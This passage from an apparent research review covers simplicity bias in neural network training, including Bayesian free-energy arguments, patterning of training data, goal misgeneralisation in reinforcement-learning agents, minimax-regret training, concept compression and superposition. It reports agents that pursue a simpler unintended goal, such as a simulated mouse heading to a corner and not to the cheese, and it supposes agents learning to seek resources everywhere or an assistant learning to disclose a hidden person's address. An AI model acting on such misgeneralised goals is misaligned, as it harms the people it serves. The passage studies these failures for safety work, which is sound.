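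The loss on each exception matters as much as the number of exceptions, so the complex solution replaces a confidently wrong simplification sooner than one that hedges. A loss of one nat is mild, since the simplified solution still gives the correct answer a probability of 37%. If it gives the correct answer only 1%, each exception adds 4.6 nats, and the switch comes at 100,000 requests, after about 100 exceptions.

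Human values probably have many unrelated kinds of exception. If a network can learn them one at a time, the formula applies to each kind separately. A kind that adds 4 to the LLC and occurs once in 10,000 requests has the same ratio as before, so the network would learn it at about 527,000 requests. If the kind occurred once in a million requests instead, the network would need about 72 million. Intermediate solutions would therefore get the common exceptions right but the rarest ones wrong.

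Holding the LLC difference fixed, as above, is a simplification because the LLC depends on the data. A new mix of requests would change both solutions' LLCs as well as their losses.

### Transformers that left the simpler solution

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for this kind of switch in small transformers. Each training sequence contained 16 input-output pairs. Each input was a list of eight random numbers. To get the output, the researchers multiplied each number by a hidden coefficient, summed the results and added some noise. They call a set of eight coefficients a task. The transformer had to predict each output from the earlier pairs, so it had to work out the task from the sequence.

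Each network trained on a fixed set of between one and 32,768 tasks, except for one that trained on an unlimited supply. Two strategies work well. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the coefficients from the pairs and can handle any task. A memorising strategy stores the set of tasks and checks which ones fit the pairs so far. For any finite set, memorising has the lowest possible population loss on the training distribution, although its advantage shrinks as the set grows. It does worse than ridge regression on new tasks.

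The free energy formula suggests that the course of training depends on the number of tasks. With few tasks, memorising should be simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training should go straight to it. With an intermediate number, memorising should be more accurate but more complex, so training should approach ridge regression first and then move towards memorising. With very many tasks, the gain from memorising should be too small for the network to switch to it before training ends.

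Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, without weight decay, and found all three patterns. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising strategy, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards the level of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised. The rise began later when there were more tasks, at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128.

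Carroll and colleagues then estimated the LLCs of the finished networks. For the memorising networks, the estimate rose with the number of tasks and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the point where the detour began, as the explanation requires. But these results support the explanation only partly. The estimates stopped rising above 32 tasks, which surprised the researchers and may mean that the networks implemented the memorising strategy incompletely. No network trained on several hundred tasks reached the memorising solution, so the solution's LLC at those task counts is unknown. Most of the sampling runs also failed one standard convergence check. The researchers thought the check was too sensitive, because the estimates drifted by less than 2% in 22 of the 25 runs they examined.

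Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the trade-off between loss and complexity occurs in real training. But here the simpler solution generalised better. A designer who wanted a network that could solve any problem of this type would have done best to stop training early, before the network replaced its general method with a stored list. The formula ranks solutions by loss and LLC alone, and both a crude rule and a good general principle can have a low LLC. Simplicity leads to misalignment only if the simpler solution drops distinctions that people care about.

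### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

The formula is an approximation for large n that omits several smaller terms. One is −(m − 1) log log n, where m, the multiplicity, is another property of the basin's shape. At 527,000 examples log log n is about 2.6, so this term is negligible next to 527 nats unless m is large. The remaining terms, which include the contribution of the prior, stay bounded as n grows but can matter a good deal in small samples. If they favoured the simplified solution by an extra 50 nats in the staff records example, the switch would move from about 527,000 requests to 581,000. Carroll and colleagues assume that such terms cancel between the two solutions, and list this as a limitation of their explanation.

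The bigger gap is between Bayesian inference and SGD. *Math for AI safety* notes that Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other training methods as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), SGD would sample from a version of the posterior if the steps and batches were small and the noise from random batches varied slowly as the weights changed. This version has a temperature, which sets how much misfit the sampling allows. The temperature rises with the step size and falls with the size of the batch and the dataset. Using the full dataset at every step corresponds to a temperature of zero, so no noise moves the weights from one basin to another. If this is right, the trade-off between fit and simplicity depends partly on settings that developers choose for other reasons.

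These conditions may not hold in neural networks. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) objects that an earlier model linking SGD to Bayesian inference requires the loss around every minimum to rise as the square of the distance, like a simple bowl. Neural networks have degenerate minima, with flat directions and crossing valleys that give them low LLCs, so the model fails in the cases where the theory is most needed.

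*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) does handle degenerate minima. It studies gradient descent with added noise and finds a pull towards the more degenerate parts of the set of minima. The pull grows without limit close to those parts, which supports the idea that noisy training tends towards simple solutions. But the paper compares only settings with the same loss, and leaves open whether something similar holds for settings that nearly minimise the loss. The simplified solution in the staff records example is such a near-minimum, so the case that matters most for human values is still unproved.

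### What would keep training at the simpler solution

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the formula to training by hypothesizing that SGD after more steps behaves like the posterior with more data. If so, training would reach the simplified solution and then leave it, as the transformers with 16 to 128 tasks did. It would stay there only if something else kept it there.

The most obvious reason a simpler solution wins is that the data or the training run ends too early. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, every sequence was new, so the number of steps and the amount of data grew together. Developers who fine-tune a model may instead train on a small dataset several times. A second pass adds steps but no new exceptions, and the network can lower its loss on old exceptions by memorising them one by one, without learning the rule behind them. The hypothesis does not specify whether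 steps on repeated data count as more data.

Distance in weight space could also keep a network from reaching a better solution. Posterior probability can shift from one region to another however far apart they are, but gradient descent has to get there in small steps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that each region contains a local minimum of the population loss. No downhill direction leads out of such a minimum, even if a better solution exists elsewhere, so only the noise from random batches could move the network out. But if the apparent minimum does have a downhill direction, training will eventually follow it, though perhaps slowly.

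A fixed penalty on the weights would keep its influence as data accumulate, whereas the influence of a prior fades because n multiplies the loss but not the prior. Weight decay, as described earlier, adds the same penalty to the average loss whatever the size of the dataset. With a penalty strength of 0.0001, an extra squared norm of 20 adds 0.001, the same amount that getting the exceptions wrong adds in the staff records example. If the aligned solution needs more extra norm than that, the simplified solution has the lower penalised loss, and collecting more data of the same kind will not change this.

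With 362 or more tasks, Carroll and colleagues' transformers never left the simpler solution, ridge regression, although the memorising strategy has a slightly lower loss and should eventually replace it. The networks may have lacked the capacity to store so many tasks, and smaller networks did stop memorising at a slightly lower number of tasks. Training may also have been too short. Or the networks may have lost the ability to change, since earlier work on similar transformers found that many weights collapsed to near zero late in training. Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about the cause. So there is direct evidence that training can pass through a simpler solution with a higher loss, but much less evidence about when it would stay there.

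### Steering the choice through the data

If the data determine the loss and the LLC of each solution, developers might be able to change the data so that the solution they want wins. Wang and Murfet develop this idea in *Patterning*. They aim to find training data that produce a chosen structure in a network, whereas interpretability research usually aims to identify the structures a network has already learned.

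Their method relies on susceptibilities, which predict how a property of the network will respond if one training example counts for more. The researchers sample many settings of the weights around a trained solution. For each setting they record the property they want to change, called the observable, and the loss on the example. The susceptibility is

−covariance (observable, loss on the example − average loss)

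Suppose there are only two settings, equally probable and with the same average loss. The first has a loss of 0.2 on the example and an observable of 1, and the second has a loss of 0.6 and an observable of 3. The covariance is 0.2, so the susceptibility is −0.2. Giving the example more weight makes the first setting more probable, which lowers the expected observable.

A table of susceptibilities, with one row for each observable and one column for each example, turns the problem into a set of linear equations. Patterning starts from the desired change and solves for the smallest reweighting of the examples that should produce it. The prediction holds strictly only for very small reweightings, and no reweighting of the available data can produce some changes.

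Wang and Murfet first tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "the cat" appeared earlier, the circuit predicts "cat" the next time "the" comes up. When they gave zero weight to the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, it barely formed. When they doubled or quadrupled the weight of those tokens, the circuit formed sooner. The networks trained with quadruple weight often had three of the attention heads that do the copying, compared with one or sometimes two in normal training.

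In their other main experiment, they trained transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, so a network could get all the training examples right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. They then tested the networks on the excluded strings to see which rule each had learned. After training on the original data, 100 networks averaged 31% accuracy on these strings, because most had learned to count.

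The researchers used the susceptibilities to find strings that would be correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding more of these strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution but barely changed that of the counting solution. All 100 networks trained on this data learned to count, and the average accuracy fell to 0.4%. Both rules give the correct answer for every added string, so the new examples contained no evidence for counting over nesting. A dataset can thus push networks towards a simpler rule even when every label is correct, and a developer would not find the problem by checking the labels.

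Steering the other way was harder. The researchers added strings with nearly equal counts, hoping to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, but the LLC fell for both solutions, with the larger drop for nesting. The intervention therefore worked through a different mechanism than planned, possibly because the change in the data was too large for the linear prediction to hold. Both solutions had the same training loss in this task, so the result concerns underspecification and leaves open whether patterning can help an aligned solution against a simpler one when the two differ in loss.

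Another obstacle is that calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because training compute grows faster with model size than the compute needed to measure one checkpoint.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, have since applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters that tended to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. Their observables were the model's losses on three parts of a benchmark. The better answer is longer or more formatted in the easy part, the worse answer is longer or more formatted in the hard part, and the two answers match in style in the normal part. To get a model that did worse on the easy part and better on the hard part, they reweighted the existing training pairs and trained again.

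After reweighting, accuracy on the hard part rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. The original figure was worse than guessing, so style had been overriding correctness. Accuracy on the easy part fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. The reweighted model relied less on style but was no better overall at judging answers. A finer target, which also separated subjects such as code and chat, raised overall accuracy to 68.6% but lowered the score on a second benchmark by 4.3 points.

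As a side effect, the reweighting made the reward model much worse at judging answers to requests that touch on safety but deserve a reply. Wang and colleagues traced most of this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with a further experiment. The same weights reduced the bias in a smaller and a larger model of the same family without new measurements, and partly worked in a model from another family. One set of measurements can therefore serve several models, and the transfer suggests that the weights reflect something about the data and not just about one network.

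In this case the researchers already knew what the shortcut was and had a benchmark that distinguished it from correctness. The designers of the staff records assistant would need test requests that have either a verified account or a legitimate purpose, but not both. If they could write such requests, they would already know which distinction was missing and could add the cases directly to the training data. Patterning could then reduce the number of cases they need, but it would not find a missing distinction that none of their tests measures.

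## An agent that learns a simpler goal before the intended one

The free energy formula compares solutions by how badly they fit labelled examples, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning has no labels. It learns from the rewards it receives for its actions, so its behaviour affects which situations it learns from. Elliott and colleagues adapted the formula to such agents and tested it on a simulated mouse that was supposed to find cheese. For long stretches of training, the mouse headed for the corner where the cheese often was, even when the cheese was somewhere else.

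### Regret in place of loss

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is the record of one whole episode. The regret of a policy is the gap between the average reward it earns and the most that any policy could earn. Instead of the probability of the correct answer, Elliott and colleagues multiply the weight of each setting w by exp(−regret), following an older idea in control theory that treats cheaper behaviour as more probable. After n trajectories, the weight of w is

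exp(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w)

where φ(w) is the prior and Gₙ(w) is the regret estimated from the trajectories.

This estimate needs a correction, because the trajectories come from earlier versions of the agent, which behaved differently. If a candidate policy is twice as likely as the earlier one to choose the actions in a trajectory, that trajectory counts double. With this correction, Elliott and colleagues prove a formula of the same form as before:

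Fₙ(U) ≈ n Gₙ(u) + λ(u) log n

The critical sample size follows as before, with the simpler policy's extra regret in place of its extra loss.

The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best policy would earn on average from the same start. This holds in a maze where every move has a fixed result, but it fails where luck affects the reward. If a bet pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, the best average is 0.5, but a winning episode earns 1.

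For a policy that is only locally the best, such as a simplified solution, the formula also requires a limit on how much the regret estimates vary nearby. This limit holds automatically for the best policy, but researchers have to check it separately for any other. The theorem also requires activation functions that are smooth in a strict sense. The experiment's network uses ReLU, which has a kink at zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. Elliott and colleagues use the theory to predict qualitatively that regret should fall in sudden steps and that the LLC should rise at each one.

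### The cheese-in-the-corner experiment

The grid is 13 by 13 squares, but the outer ring is wall, which leaves 11 by 11 for the mouse and the cheese. They start on different squares, so there are 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible states. The mouse can move up, down, left or right. If it reaches the cheese on step T, it earns a reward of γ^(T−1), where γ is a discount factor that makes the reward higher for faster routes. With γ at 0.98, a ten-step route earns about 0.83.

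The cheese is in the top-left corner in a fraction 1 − α of the episodes. In the remaining fraction α, it is equally likely to be on any square. Whenever α is above zero, a mouse can earn the maximum reward only by always moving towards the cheese, which is the intended goal.

Elliott and colleagues trained convolutional networks with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Each update used 9,600 episodes. They estimated LLCs for 25 networks with different random starting weights, all trained with α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98. The networks typically passed through three policies:

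| Policy | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Cheese-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The mouse kept each of the first two policies for a long time and then changed quickly. At each change, regret fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose, as predicted. The weight norm rose steadily from about 70 to 77, so it would not have revealed the changes. After the mouse had learned to seek the cheese, the LLC estimate slowly fell, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues take this to mean that the network came to represent the same policy more simply.

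They chose these values of α and γ because this combination produced both changes most often, but their automatic test still found all three policies in only 23 of the 25 runs. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse went from drifting to seeking the cheese without learning the corner-seeking policy in between. A higher γ penalizes slow routes less, so the mouse gains less by replacing the drift with a direct path to the corner. Whether it learned the intermediate goal therefore depended partly on how much the designers rewarded speed.

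### Why the corner lasted so long

The corner-seeking policy fit the training episodes poorly. A mouse that moves only up and left can't reach the cheese unless the cheese is above it, to its left, or both. Counting the positions shows that this holds in 29% of the states with uniform placement. With α at 0.6, the corner-seeking mouse therefore misses the cheese in about 42% of all training episodes.

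The mouse kept going to the corner for much longer than the free energy formula predicts. The corner-seeking policy misses cheese, so its average reward is about 0.37 lower, and its LLC estimate is about 202 lower. With these numbers, the formula gives a critical sample size of roughly 4,600 episodes, less than half of a single update. Yet in the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the mouse was still seeking the corner after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes. The comparison is rough, because the LLC estimates are noisy and a posterior with a higher temperature would switch later. But it suggests that something other than the Bayesian preference kept the mouse going to the corner. Elliott and colleagues describe the relation between their posterior and SGD as an open problem.

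One possible cause is a lack of exploration. REINFORCE learns only from actions the agent takes, and a mouse that almost never moves right or down will almost never find cheese in those directions. This would delay learning the intended policy even if it were no more complex than the one learned first. An experiment that forced the mouse to try all four directions could help distinguish between the two explanations.

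Whatever the cause, stopping that run at 2,000 updates would have left an agent with the wrong goal. Elliott and colleagues contrast this with the common assumption that early policies are rough versions of later ones. The corner-seeking mouse navigates well, but to the wrong place. They also suggest, without testing it, that an agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources everywhere, because one habit could be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each environment.

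With the values of α and γ in the table, further training usually removed the simpler goal. In other experiments, the agent still had the simpler goal when training ended.

### Agents that kept the simpler goal

The first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation used training environments in which the intended goal and a simpler one always coincided. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents still avoided the enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, agents went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Training of this kind is the same as setting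 α to zero, and the goal is underspecified because the reward never distinguishes the intended goal from the simpler one.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons why an agent might learn the unintended goal. That goal may depend on simpler features, or provide reward more often and so be easier to learn from. Only the first is a form of simplicity bias. In another test, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Their training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference for colour must have come from the network or the training method.

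More varied training helped, but some tasks needed more variation than others. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and agents kept using location as a guide until this region was quite large. Agents trained with smaller regions kept a simplified goal even though some of their training levels contradicted it.

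Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how common such levels need to be. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the simpler goal perfectly and still do badly on the intended one. Their grid, which Elliott and colleagues later simplified, had random inner walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%.

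They first prove that ordinary training can fail when these levels are rare. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. An agent that earns nothing on those levels and does perfectly on the rest loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this agent. The proof shows only that this can happen, and simplicity bias is one reason it might.

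This happened in the experiments. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents still learned to go to the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. When 1% were, the reward contradicted the simpler goal throughout training, but the agents still had that goal at the end. This is much closer to the staff records problem than the original CoinRun experiment is, in which the training levels contained no exceptions.

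The threshold was lower in a second maze, where the simpler goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese. There, agents learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels distinguished the two goals. Running ordinary training for much longer made it only slightly more robust. When the researchers tested trained agents with the cheese in many positions, some agents found it in only part of the maze.

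In their main runs, Elliott and colleagues placed the cheese uniformly in 40% to 70% of episodes, far above the 10% threshold, which may help explain why their agents usually went on to learn the intended goal. But they also used a different learning algorithm and a grid without inner walls, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### Training on the levels with the highest regret

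Ordinary training maximises the average reward, and a serious failure on rare levels barely lowers that average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax regret instead, which minimises the agent's maximum regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward on a level. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary picks more of those levels until the agent learns to look for the cheese.

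An adversary that minimized reward could choose impossible mazes, where walls cut off the cheese, every agent earns zero, and there is nothing to learn. Regret in these mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation in an idealised case. If the agent can observe everything relevant about a level, a single policy can in principle be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. An agent within 0.01 of that minimum has regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of levels, including one made entirely of distinguishing levels.

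The researchers tested two practical versions. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the highest-regret levels for training. The other version, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small random changes to the ones it keeps, such as moving a wall. Both need an estimate of the best possible reward on each level. For this, the researchers used either the highest reward the agent had achieved there or an exact value from an algorithm that solves the level.

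In the corner maze, all regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some still worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret values was highly robust in all three environments at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000. The other versions failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, because the adversary seldom found them. When the training mix had none, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

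In the third environment, the regret estimates were wrong, and ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The mouse earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing ones had ten keys and three chests, so an agent that valued keys for their own sake would waste time collecting them. With only three chests, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance, so their best past reward underestimated what was possible, and the regret estimates for these levels were too low.

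Unlike patterning and the redesigned activation functions, minimax regret does not require the designers to know the shortcut in advance, because the adversary finds it by searching for large failures. For the staff records assistant, the adversary might find requests where a verified employee asks for the address of someone in hiding, even if no designer had considered them.

But the adversary could do this only if it could generate such requests and the reward correctly marked the harmful answers as failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. Such an error could do extra damage. If the reward wrongly penalised the assistant for refusing to give out the address, the refusal would look like high regret, and the adversary would keep choosing that request until the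 assistant learned to comply.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot observe everything relevant. Two requests may look identical although only one puts someone in danger, so no policy can handle both correctly. This makes some regret unavoidable, and under this objective the agent has no incentive to improve on other requests once its regret on them is below that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refined version of the objective could address this.

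## What compression does to learned concepts

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had never learned to pursue it. A network can also keep a concept but represent it too coarsely. For example, an assistant might represent consent without distinguishing a colleague who agreed freely from one who agreed under pressure.

### Rate and distortion

Information theory describes this kind of loss with two quantities, rate and distortion. The rate is the number of bits a compressed description keeps about which item it refers to. The distortion is the average error from treating every item in a group like the group's average member. Keeping fewer bits means larger groups, so more of a concept's members are treated alike.

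Suppose we rate the risk of harm from four requests for personal information as 0, 1, 9 and 10, and define distortion as the average squared distance from the group's mean.

| Grouping | Rate (bits) | Distortion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Low risk (0, 1) and high risk (9, 10) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each request separate | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If rate and distortion count equally, the best choice is two groups, which loses the difference between 9 and 10. If distortion counts ten times as much, the sums become 205, 3.5 and 2, so keeping all four apart is best. How much detail is worth keeping therefore depends on how heavily errors count.

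Rarity matters less to this calculation than one might expect. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest carry no risk, giving the dangerous request its own group adds only about 0.011 bits per request, because nearly every request belongs to the same group. With equal weights, the separate group is worthwhile if the dangerous request lies more than about 3.4 units from the rest, compared with 2 units for a distinction that divides the requests in half.

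But the rate measures only the information needed to state which group a request belongs to. A network also has to recognise the exception, which may require it to represent consent, purpose and danger. The LLC measures this added complexity, which does not shrink in proportion to the exception's frequency.

### Everyday concepts in models and people

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used rate and distortion to compare language models with people. The human data came from three psychology studies of the 1970s that together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Participants rated how good an example each item was of its category, such as "robin" for birds or "chair" for furniture. These are everyday concepts, not values, so the results bear on values only by analogy.

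Shani and colleagues examined more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they needed each word's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to encode it. They used the k-means algorithm to sort the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories, putting nearby embeddings together. They then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups.

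Every model scored above chance, typically about 0.55 at its best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger. The scores for input embeddings, which encode words without context, are less certain. The paper gives a mean of about 0.45, but the individual scores in its appendix are all below 0.3.

The models did much worse on typicality, which is how good an example of a category people consider an item to be. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close their embeddings were to that of their category name, then compared this ranking with people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Most generative models scored below 0.2, while Word2Vec, a much simpler method from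 2013, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The layers that separated the categories best tended to match people's typicality ratings less closely than the input embeddings did.

The broad categories were clear in the embeddings, but the gradations within them mostly were not. However, the test measured only distances between embeddings. A model whose embeddings place "robin" and "penguin" equally close to "bird" might still answer correctly when asked which is the more typical bird.

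To compare the overall trade-off, Shani and colleagues added the two quantities together:

L = rate + β × distortion

With β set to 1, the groups derived from the models had a lower L than the human categories, regardless of the number of groups. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep details that look inefficient but support flexible reasoning.

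The comparison partly guarantees this result. The researchers calculated distortion from the models' own embeddings, and k-means searches for groups that make this distortion small. Nobody chose the human categories to fit those embeddings, so they were likely to score worse even if the models had lost no detail. Among 13 models, a low L also did not predict scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The typicality result is better evidence of lost detail because it does not depend on L.

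The researchers also followed one open model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. Its agreement with the human categories reached about 80% of the final level in the first tenth of training and then improved slowly. When they translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, the models' representations were more compressed than in English, and the smaller models compressed most. Shani and colleagues attribute this to the models having less training text in those languages. That would fit the free energy formula, in which less data favours a simpler solution, but they did not test this by varying the amount of text.

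### More features than dimensions

Networks also save capacity by storing several concepts in the same units. Researchers often find that a network encodes a feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in the space of its activity. A layer with 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. It can store more than 1,000 features if their directions are slightly off from right angles, which is called superposition.

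Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with a very small network. The network squeezes a list of feature values f into a shorter list x and then tries to recover the original:

x = W f

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b contains an adjustable offset for each feature. Training penalises the difference between f and f′, more heavily for more important features.

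In one example, the network had to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the least important. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

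A simplified calculation explains the opposite pairs. Suppose two features are each either 0 or 1, and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. One has importance 1 and the other a lower importance w. If the more important feature gets a dimension to itself, the network can only guess p for the other, and the expected error is w × p(1 − p). If the two share the dimension in opposite directions, the ReLU keeps them apart whenever only one is present. When both are present they cancel, and the network reports neither, so the expected error is (1 + w) × p². Sharing is better when

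p < w / (1 + 2w)

If each feature is present half the time, sharing a dimension never helps. If each is present a fifth of the time, sharing helps when the less important feature is more than a third as important as the other. If each is present one time in a hundred, sharing helps even when the less important feature is only about 1% as important. Two dimensions can hold two such pairs, the arrangement Elhage and colleagues' network learned.

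The pentagon allows a stranger error, in which the network outputs an absent feature instead of two that are present. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully present produces a reading of 0.31 for each neighbour. An offset of −0.31 removes these false readings but also lowers the true one from 1 to 0.69. When two features that are not neighbours are both present, their directions add up to an arrow that points exactly along the direction of the feature between them. After the offset, the readings are 0 for both present features and 0.31 for the absent one between them.

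Superposition works best when features rarely occur together, but values have to be traded off when several considerations apply at once. An assistant might handle medical emergencies and threats of violence correctly when they occur separately but misread a request that involves both. This is an extrapolation from a toy model, and Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear what generalises to real networks.

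In these examples, all the features are equally rare. A network is more likely to drop a single rare feature among common ones. As with the exceptions in the staff records example, dropping it adds little to the average loss unless errors on it count very heavily.

### Superposition in larger networks

This problem is less severe in wider networks, even with the same number of features per dimension. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a measure of this ratio from Elhage and colleagues, the sum of the squared weights in W divided by the number of dimensions. A pentagon with directions of length one has five features in two dimensions, or 2.5 features per dimension. The same ratio does less harm in a wide network because directions there can overlap less. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which is 0.5 in two dimensions but about 0.0002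 in 4,096.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 theory in which the loss due to overlapping features falls in proportion to 1/width, so doubling the width halves it. This may be one reason why larger language models make better predictions, but the paper does not treat this mechanism as established in language models.

Whether a stored feature is usable also depends on how later layers read it. Shi and colleagues show that when two sparse features share one dimension, a ReLU can recover nearly all the variation in both as they become rarer, while any linear method misses at least half. A linear method that must work for any k features present at once needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². More elaborate methods need a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

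Combining features can take more capacity than storing them. According to the survey, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. If values behave similarly, a network might represent consent, purpose and danger separately but lack the capacity to weigh them against each other correctly.

### Faint features that the network still uses

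A network can also preserve a distinction in a form that is easy to overlook. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 binary digits. The easy question was whether a particular digit was a one, and the hard question was whether four other digits contained an odd number of ones. The networks answered both perfectly on new examples.

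Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the output each answer accounted for. The easy answer accounted for over 50% and the hard one for only around 5%, even though both play the same role at that point, since the network only has to read them off.

Such a gap need not affect the output. If the easy answer changes a layer's activity by 3 units and the hard one changes it by 1, the easy answer produces nine times as much variation, because variation grows with the square of the change. The output can still depend equally on both if the weaker signal gets three times the weight.

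To confirm that the network used both signals, Lampinen and colleagues pushed its activity along the direction of one answer at a time. This reversed that answer for every example without changing the other, except when the push along the hard direction was extremely large. The hard answer took a smaller push to reverse than the easy one, so a faint feature may be less robust to disturbances.

Part of the gap came from the order of learning. Networks that learned the hard feature first represented it more strongly, although the easy one still dominated. Much of the rest arose because a complex feature can be computed in several ways, which spreads its signal over more directions. Features present in 10% of the examples also accounted for less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the networks had learned both perfectly. A distinction that is both complex and rare,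 like the exceptions in the staff records example, would therefore be represented especially weakly.

The pattern has exceptions. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Dropout combined with Adam, a common optimiser, slightly reversed the bias in small networks by the end of training.

These findings limit what researchers can learn about fidelity by looking inside a model. An assistant may take consent into account even if its internal signal for consent is faint, but many analysis methods treat strong signals as the important ones. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but could only guess at the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into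 simpler components, are trained to reproduce that activity, so they may also favour strong features over faint ones.

Intervening on a feature, by changing it and watching the output, can confirm that the network uses it, but researchers normally choose which features to change with the same methods that overlook faint ones. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to searching under a streetlight. They give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can depend on information that no simple inspection would find. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, since unexplained behaviour is evidence of a feature that the analysis has missed.

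Faint features can also go largely unused in later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a finished network's representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, which resembles gradient starvation. A network can therefore represent a distinction well enough for its original task while a system built on it learns a simplified version.

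### Pruning and quantisation

Developers often compress a trained model further to make it cheaper to run. Pruning removes weights or units that seem to contribute little. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and a four-bit weight can hold only one of 16 numbers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues claim that such methods worsen the loss of complex values.

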